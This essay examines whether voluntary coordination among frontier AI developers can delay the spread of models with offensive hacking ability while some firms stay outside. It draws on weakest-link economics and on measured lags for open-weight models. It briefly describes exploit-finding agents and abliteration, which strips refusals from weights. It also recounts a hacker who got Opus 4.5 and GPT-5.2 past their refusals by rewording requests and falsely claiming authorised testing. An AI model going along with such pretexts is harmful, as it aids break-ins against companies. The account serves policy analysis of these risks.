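# Can coordination among frontier AI developers contain dangerous offensive capabilities when some firms stay outside?

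## What are developers coordinating on, and who stays outside?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2026 several of them withheld models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems, gave defenders early access to such models, or called for the whole industry to slow down. They share a worry about offensive capability, which is a model's ability to help carry out serious attacks. For now, that mainly means finding and exploiting flaws in software. No arrangement so far includes every company that could build such a model. A developer that takes part in an arrangement is a member of it, and one that could build comparable models but does not take part is an outsider. How much members can achieve while outsiders continue developing these models depends a good deal on what the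 members have promised, which is less than the announcements suggest.

### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do something its programmers never intended. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. If someone sends 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction, the sender can choose what the computer does next. An input that does this is called an exploit.

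A large language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, including program code, bug reports and repairs, and so picks up enough about code to read an unfamiliar program and spot a missing check. Reading alone produces many false alarms, but developers now connect models to tools and run them as agents, which can test their guesses by opening files, running commands and looking at the results. An agent picks a suspicious piece of code, writes an input that should break it and runs the program. If nothing breaks, it revises its guess and tries again. If the program crashes, the agent reads the crash report and tries to turn the crash into control, sometimes by chaining several flaws that would do little harm on their own. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song cited two test suites, CyberGym and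 ExploitGym, as evidence that agents can now do this with flaws in real software.

A defender takes almost all the same steps. Anyone who wants to repair a program has to find the flaw first, and the best way to convince the program's maintainers that the flaw is serious is to show them a working exploit. Penetration testing, in which an owner asks someone to break into the owner's own system, differs from a real break-in mainly because the owner has given permission. The steps differ only afterwards, when the defender writes a repair and gets people to install it, while the attacker picks a victim.

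A developer therefore can't train a model in the defensive half of the skill without the offensive half. It can make the model refuse some requests, such as writing software to steal files, and it can try to find out who is asking. Both filters are imprecise, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that the company's safeguards may interfere with legitimate security work while it calibrates them. Because nobody knows how to separate the two halves of the skill, much of what developers call responsible release is an attempt to screen users.

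### Denial and delay

Containment means keeping a capability from people who would misuse it. The aim can be permanent denial, so that they never get it, or delay, so that they get it later, ideally after defenders have repaired most of what it could break.

Denial works only if every developer able to build the model, now or in the future, holds it back. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines the result for everyone. Delay is less demanding and can work even when some developers stay outside. It requires a long enough capability lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in an outsider's model, and defenders who use that time productively.

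The developers mostly hope to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than prevent it. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". The essay comes closest to prevention when it proposes that governments ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons, but even that would restrict what people may do with models rather than the spread of the capabilities themselves. The fair test of these efforts is therefore how much time they gain and what defenders do with it, rather than whether the capability eventually spreads.

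### What members have promised

Restricted release means giving a model only to selected users. Developers usually pair it with defensive sharing, which gives defenders early access to the model, or to the flaws it finds, so they can repair their systems first. The idea extends coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an old custom among security researchers in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

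Anthropic announced its programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, in early April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners other than Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run large cloud businesses. Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple make chips, network equipment or devices, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also let in more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The partners are to use it for defence. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*, Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code,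 and run penetration tests. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

The programme grew quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations, each of which has to meet entry requirements, were joining the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, had already identified the bottleneck as checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

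The partner list is closer to a customer list than a pact among competitors, although it includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models. As partners, these companies receive a tool for examining the software they are responsible for. Using it defensively does not limit how they release their own models.

OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits users by application, whereas Glasswing began with a list of named partners. In mid-April 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to a tiered version of the programme. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a demonstration in Washington for about 50 federal cyber defence staff, and briefings for state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Government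 applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

OpenAI sets access according to who the user is and how far it trusts them. In *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, it recommends GPT‑5.5 with the access programme's permissions to most defensive teams, and it also offers a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber. Researchers who need more capable or more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only tier. Even after approval, OpenAI uses automated monitors to detect suspicious activity, and it forbids all users from extracting other people's data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems destructively or without authorisation.

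Rival firms run Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber separately, without a joint agreement. Each firm picks its own users and can change its terms without asking the other, and OpenAI does not appear among Glasswing's launch partners. Each program's rules bind the people who receive the model. Only the developer's own judgement keeps it from releasing the model more widely, and it may revise that judgement if a competitor does so first.

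The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to an agreement among competitors. It is an industry-supported non-profit that launched in July 2023, and its director, Meserole (2026), named its six members in testimony to a subcommittee hearing in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 every member firm signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* set out what it covers:

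- weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model, with details of the likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern, which include offensive cyber capability, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability of a model to act on its own

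In the update, the Forum reports that members have shared the kinds of information covered, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. That is a real achievement for such fierce competitors, but it is still some way from containment. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange as voluntary, and it covers only information, not decisions about releasing models. A member that finds its new model can write reliable exploits may warn the other five and then release the model anyway.

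Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It would affect what developers build as well as who gets to use it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing. The employees observed that every company and country faced heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

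Their employers' leaders followed on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published the pacing essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, posted "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. The four statements were separate, with no common text or signatures. Google's support consists of Hassabis's post.

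The posts did not commit anyone to a slower pace. Amodei committed Anthropic to one step of the plan, giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, and Amodei was proposing legislation to cover the rest.

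Several declarations also came out in autumn 2026. The most detailed is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which French President Emmanuel Macron's office published on 9 November after a meeting of political leaders, executives and researchers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting outside evaluation, but only where it is appropriate and proportionate, and in line with existing practice.

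The language is weaker on other matters. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip the safeguards from a model, and they "recognize the importance" of internal risk management. All signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little where those authorities have set none. No clause requires a developer to withhold a model above some level of offensive capability. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the document has no teeth.

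Two other texts have different signatories. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December, with ten points on "human-centred" development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

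### Who is in and who is out

The list of Paris Call endorsers varies by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as of 9 November, when the text was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appears. The wording also differs slightly, as the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not.

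The table uses the Dutch list for the Paris Call, Anthropic's launch list for Glasswing, Meserole's testimony for the Forum and Berkowitz's account for the pacing statements. For the White House accord, it uses Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The table lists only OpenAI under Trusted Access for Cyber because that program admits users rather than other developers.

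| Developer | Restricted release (Glasswing, Trusted Access) | Frontier Model Forum | Pacing statements, 12 September | White House accord | Paris Call, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Runs Glasswing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Runs Trusted Access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Glasswing launch partner | Yes | Yes (Hassabis) | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Glasswing launch partner | Yes | No | No | Yes |
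| Amazon | Glasswing launch partner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta | Not a launch partner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Not a launch partner | No | Yes (Musk) | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI (France) | Not a launch partner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | None among launch partners | No | No | No | No |

Whether a company is an outsider depends on the arrangement. Every company in the table except the Chinese developers takes part in at least one, but only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all of those listed. Google backed pacing in September but stayed out of the Paris Call in November. Meta exchanges information through the Forum and joined the White House accord, but it did not join the pacing statements or the Paris Call.

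A "no" in the table also doesn't necessarily mean that a company refused. Some companies may not have been invited, or may not have made a statement on the Saturday in question. A firm that disagrees with one plan may also still join another. Huamani and Chan report that in September Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, attacked Amodei's proposals as rule-making by a few powerful labs in one country. Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later.

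### Outsiders of different kinds

A domestic rival that declines to join is, in principle, the easiest outsider to deal with. Meta, for example, has declined to join the pacing statements. It is subject to the same legislature and courts as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a statute could require it to follow the rule that members adopt voluntarily. If such a rival offers its model only as an online service, it can also add monitoring, close abusive users' accounts or withdraw the model after release.

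A law in the members' country does not solve the problem of developers under other governments, and China is the hard case. Stanciuc lists China and the United States as absent from the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Berkowitz saw no sign in China of a change of heart like the one among American executives. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that haven't slowed would overtake them. He favours talks with China combined with continued export controls, and notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

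Publishers of open weights pose a difficulty because of how they release their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor traffic or close accounts. They can also alter it, for example through abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. If the publisher later decides that the release was a mistake, it can't recall the copies.

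A company that publishes open weights can sign a declaration and still stay outside every restricted-release scheme. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have both published open weights, signed the Paris Call, as did Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading such weights. Signing committed them to little on open weights. The text mentions abliteration only as a risk to address while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, and its promise of a shutdown mechanism covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies.

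More than one of these descriptions can fit the same company. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights is beyond the reach of American law and cannot take the model back. American law does apply to an American developer that publishes its weights, but a statute passed after the release would change only what the developer does next.

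## Why might one outside developer be enough to undo the restraint of the rest?

A criminal who wants a model that can write exploits needs only one. If eight companies can build such a model and seven of them keep it from the public, the criminal will go to the eighth. If the eighth publishes its weights, nobody can recall them, and the other seven can't keep the capability from anyone who can run a copy. Who gets the model therefore depends on the least restrained developer able to build it, not on how careful the industry is on average.

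The argument is only as good as its premises, and each of these could be false:

- At least one outsider can build a model good enough for serious attacks.
- That outsider releases it without restrictions that work.
- Attackers have the skill and the computing power to use it.
- Members' own models don't leak first. If they do, the outsider isn't what undid the restraint.
- Once attackers have one source, further sources add little.

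### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The general form of the argument comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including those who didn't help provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest.

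In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. The sum rule applies if the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined labour. The weakest-link rule applies if the wall varies in height and the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point. The best-shot rule applies if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

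Containment looks like the uneven wall, with each developer responsible for one stretch. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the height of the lowest stretch, and nobody else gains by building higher. When participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high security costs. If all the participants were identical, their number would make no difference. A new frontier developer therefore weakens containment mainly if restraint is more costly for it than for the existing ones.

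Hirshleifer was more optimistic. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they can leave the work to others, but under the weakest-link rule they can't, so the shortfall should be smaller. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory with subjects who moved in turn. Their results supported the theory's prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

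A later experiment, *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), studied goods that a group receives only if contributions reach a threshold, without telling subjects exactly where the threshold was. This uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, where others can't make up for one person's low contribution. AI developers don't know exactly how good at hacking a model has to be before releasing it becomes a mistake, so the less encouraging result seems more relevant to them. An AI developer might also win a market by contributing nothing, an incentive the laboratory subjects didn't have.

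### The unilateralist's curse

An outsider can do damage without being greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group will take harmful steps too often.

In one model of this problem, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let p be the probability that a single agent mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. The probability that at least one agent makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent goes wrong about 16% of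 the time. The chance that at least one agent goes wrong is about 50% with four agents and 75% with eight. The estimates are right on average, but one agent is enough to take the step, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

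Meta's position on pacing would leave AI developers in much the same situation. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can take its own steps to do so. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. Meta may well be careful, but if every lab decides for itself, the public has to live with the judgement of the most optimistic lab, even when all of them are conscientious.

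Agents can reduce the curse by sharing evidence or by agreeing to follow a majority vote. An agent can also reduce it alone, by demanding stronger evidence when more others could act. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if it estimates the value of acting to be above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse afflicts naive agents rather than agents in general. An outsider could therefore remove its share of the curse without signing an agreement, if it were willing to. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. Denying the fifth nation a vote may be fair, but it would not prevent that nation from acting.

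Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics of the curse but questioned how often it matters. A city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections, because countries have built institutions for settling such disputes. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought future AI would fit all three categories. Armstrong also judged the risk low where a manufacturer or regulator can quickly correct a mistake, but a publisher of open weights can't do that.

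*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone usually benefits society. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have done much good, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The objection seems to me much stronger for a leaked document than for a hacking tool that nobody can take back.

### Eight developers and a careless release

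Suppose eight developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing it carelessly. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one careless release. If six of them join an agreement and never release carelessly, only two could still do so, and the chance falls to 36%. If seven join, it falls to 20%.

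The last column of the table keeps the other assumptions but gives one developer, perhaps a company whose business is publishing weights, a 90% chance of a careless release and makes it the last to join. The percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on which developer stays outside.

| Developers that join | Chance of a careless release if every outsider's risk is 20% | Chance if one outsider's risk is 90% |
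|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 98% |
| 1 | 79% | 97% |
| 4 | 59% | 95% |
| 6 | 36% | 92% |
| 7 | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

When every outsider's risk is 20%, six members cut the danger by more than half. Each new member also helps more than the one before, with the first lowering the risk by four percentage points and the last by twenty. But if one developer stays outside and is determined to publish, the other seven achieve almost nothing by coordinating. Even a fairly careful outsider becomes a problem if it repeats the same risk, because a 20% risk with each of five successive models amounts to a 67% risk overall.

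The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which is doubtful given the competitive pressure that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* described. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that when one developer speeds up, its competitors must follow or risk losing their position. If one careless release prompts others, the chance of that first release doesn't change, but attackers can get dangerous capabilities from more sources.

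Restraint can also tempt outsiders by leaving customers unserved. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, describes what happened after the US Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The next day, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which anyone can download. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models. Zhipu didn't build the model overnight, so the episode is better evidence that the restriction gave it a marketing opportunity than that it changed the company's decision. But if restraint by six members did raise the chance of a careless release by each of two outsiders from 20% to 40%, the chance of at least one such release would rise from 36% to 64%.

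Restraint may also spread. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a limited release shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos. If the members' example halved each outsider's risk to 10%, the figure with six members would be 19%.

Developers may also make the same mistakes. Suppose all eight rely on one safety test that has a 20% chance of missing the danger, and each would release only if the test missed it. Either all eight would make the mistake or none would. The chance of at least one careless release would be 20% with no agreement, and still 20% if six of them joined one.

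### How much delay does restraint gain?

These probabilities treat a release as something that either happens or doesn't. Since members mostly hope for delay, a more useful calculation uses dates:

**delay gained = date the first unrestrained outsider arrives − date members would have released**

If members would have released a model in April and the first unrestrained outsider has a comparable one in October, their restraint gains six months. If the outsider has one before April, their restraint gains nothing. April is when members would have released the model without the arrangement, which may be later than when they finished training it, so two months that a company would have spent on testing anyway don't count toward the gain.

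Only the first outsider to develop the capability matters, so recruiting an outsider helps only if it would have been first. Suppose one outsider would develop it after six months and another after eight. Persuading the faster one to join gains two months, while persuading only the slower one gains none. This is the weakest-link argument again, but it no longer implies that the members' restraint was worthless, because they still had the first six months.

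Members can also affect how soon outsiders catch up. Some outsiders do so partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting access to Mythos may slow this process but won't prevent others from reaching the same level. If so, the restriction gives members a little more time than their existing lead.

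When Mythos appeared in April 2026, the security executive Alex Stamos estimated that open-weight models would need "something like six months" to catch up in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, put the usual delay between closed and open models at 6 to 18 months. Both figures were informed guesses, and measured lags are more reliable.

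### Do the premises hold?

The way Mythos acquired its hacking ability suggests that outsiders could build such models too. According to ARI's *After Mythos*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the ability didn't come from specialised training. Hacking was one of many areas in which the model improved on its predecessors. Other developers pursuing general improvements should therefore develop the same ability, whether or not they are aiming for it.

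Model size may hold some outside developers back. Interconnects guessed that Mythos was about twice as large as the leading closed models, which it put at 3 to 5 trillion parameters, while the largest open models had around 1 trillion. Yet attackers may not need a model that large. R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Mythos by running many older open-weight models in parallel. However, the firms examined the same codebases Mythos had, and it is easier to find a flaw when someone has already shown that the code is worth searching.

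A capable outsider might still restrict its model, as Meta did when it delayed Muse. R Street Institute also sees signs that Beijing may limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could remove some of the most important unrestrained sources of offensive capabilities, even if no Chinese developer joined an arrangement.

Members' own restrictions don't always work, though, so an attacker may not need an outside developer. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, recounts an investigation by OALABS Research of a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing and got past refusals by rewording the requests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

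The same case suggests that attackers don't need much skill to use these models. The hacker gave vague instructions, let the AI work out the details, and was careless enough to edit a résumé on the compromised server from which the attacks came. Uren thinks a model small enough to run locally, such as Qwen 3.6, could now provide the same help. But Uren also says open-weight models can't yet run a fully automated campaign on request and mainly speed up experts' work. Lack of skill therefore seems to be a weak barrier to routine break-ins but a stronger one to finding new flaws in well-defended software.

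Computing power is a different kind of barrier, and for the largest models it means that an open release at first helps far fewer attackers than the number of downloads suggests. Interconnects estimated very roughly that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $10,000 a day, or $300,000 a month. A government or a rich criminal group could pay that, but most people who download the weights could not. An attacker would also need the software that lets a model use tools.

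Members can also lose control of their models. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic could in principle cut off such access, but stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones. Platformer points out that Mythos gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal weights. In the eight-developer example, a 3% chance of a leak from each of six members would raise the overall risk from 36% to 47%. Even if all eight joined, a 22% risk from leaks would remain, so members would still need to guard the models they already have.

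The last premise, that the first source matters and later ones hardly do, is probably too strong. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses more general rules, under which everyone's contribution can count but some count more than others. Attackers' access to AI may work like that, because a second or third open model can be cheaper to run, or better at finding a kind of flaw that the first one misses.

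Criminals' use of ordinary hacking tools offers some evidence that removing one source among several can slow attackers down without stopping them, which a strict weakest-link model would not predict. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the suppliers of malicious software. When the police shut down some programs that steal passwords and other data, criminals moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys. The police then shut that down too, and the criminals had to find alternatives again. Switching took time and effort. Other tools came back within three to six months.

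### What commentators on Mythos proposed

Most writers on Mythos in 2026 accepted that others would soon match it, but they disagreed about what that implied. Just Security wrote that restricting release "only buys time" and that safeguards can work only if every capable model has them, including Chinese open-source models. It recommended regulation at home, negotiation with China, and investment in the organisations least able to protect themselves.

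ARI made a similar case about American companies, noting that little would compel the next developer to show Anthropic's restraint. It called for independent oversight before release and for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It conceded that safety cases can't govern capabilities that spread through published research. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called for internationally coordinated audits, mandatory disclosure of performance figures, and funded access for outside researchers.

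The steps in Amodei's pacing plan differ in who has to take part. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but common limits on the pace of progress need the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and some need government support. The final step needs agreement with authoritarian governments. The weakest-link problem gets harder at each step because more parties could stay outside.

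Others thought the effort was misdirected. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. The Stimson Center warned in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that trying to control access could divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems. Interconnects opposed general bans on open models, arguing that another country would build them instead. Chatham House, writing about countries without a frontier developer, recommended shared threat information, cross-border response teams and diplomatic backchannels for a crisis.

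Uren's conclusion follows if the aim is to deny outsiders these capabilities permanently. It is less persuasive if the aim is to delay them, because Uren also expects securing government and private systems to be "a heavy lift", which would take time. The Stimson Center's objection is harder to answer. A company withholding its own model requires almost no government staff or money, but export controls and international negotiations compete with the repairs for both.

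## How soon do outsiders reach the same capability?

When members hold back, the delay they gain can't exceed their lead over the first unrestrained outsider. In hacking, the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. One of those open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has now matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a demanding test that involved attacking three simulated company networks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models, ran the test and reported the result in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November.

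### From test scores to months

Researchers measure how far outsiders lag by giving the same tests to old and new models. They find the last date on which the best closed model scored no higher than the outsider's model, and count the months since then.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, about six points behind the 157.7 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored in March. Kimi K2.6 also scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so its lag was at least five months.

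That conclusion ignores the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. To allow for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch applied this rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got an average lag of four months. The average rises to six months on the same tests under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score.

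An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) also found a lag of about three months on general benchmarks. None of these figures measures hacking specifically.

### Measurements of hacking ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these, at every level of difficulty, as the best closed models from four months earlier. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest 8 usually call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each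 with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses that leads from first entry to full control. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because they lack the skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long plan. It also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has many short tasks but few ranges.

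AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. (Z.ai is Zhipu's international name.) In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 41 such flaws and 16 milestones, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available milestones, and Mythos Preview 57%.

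In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks to place Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Who tested it, and on what | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
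| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Barry, index of hacking benchmarks | The closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | AISI, three new ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

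The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if its failures are partly random, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same step.

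These prices also make computing power less of a barrier. An attacker doesn't need to own a hundred expensive chips, because companies host open-weight models and sell access by the token. A host can monitor its customers, but an attacker can switch to another host. Attackers who want to use only their own machine have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

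### Why the estimates differ

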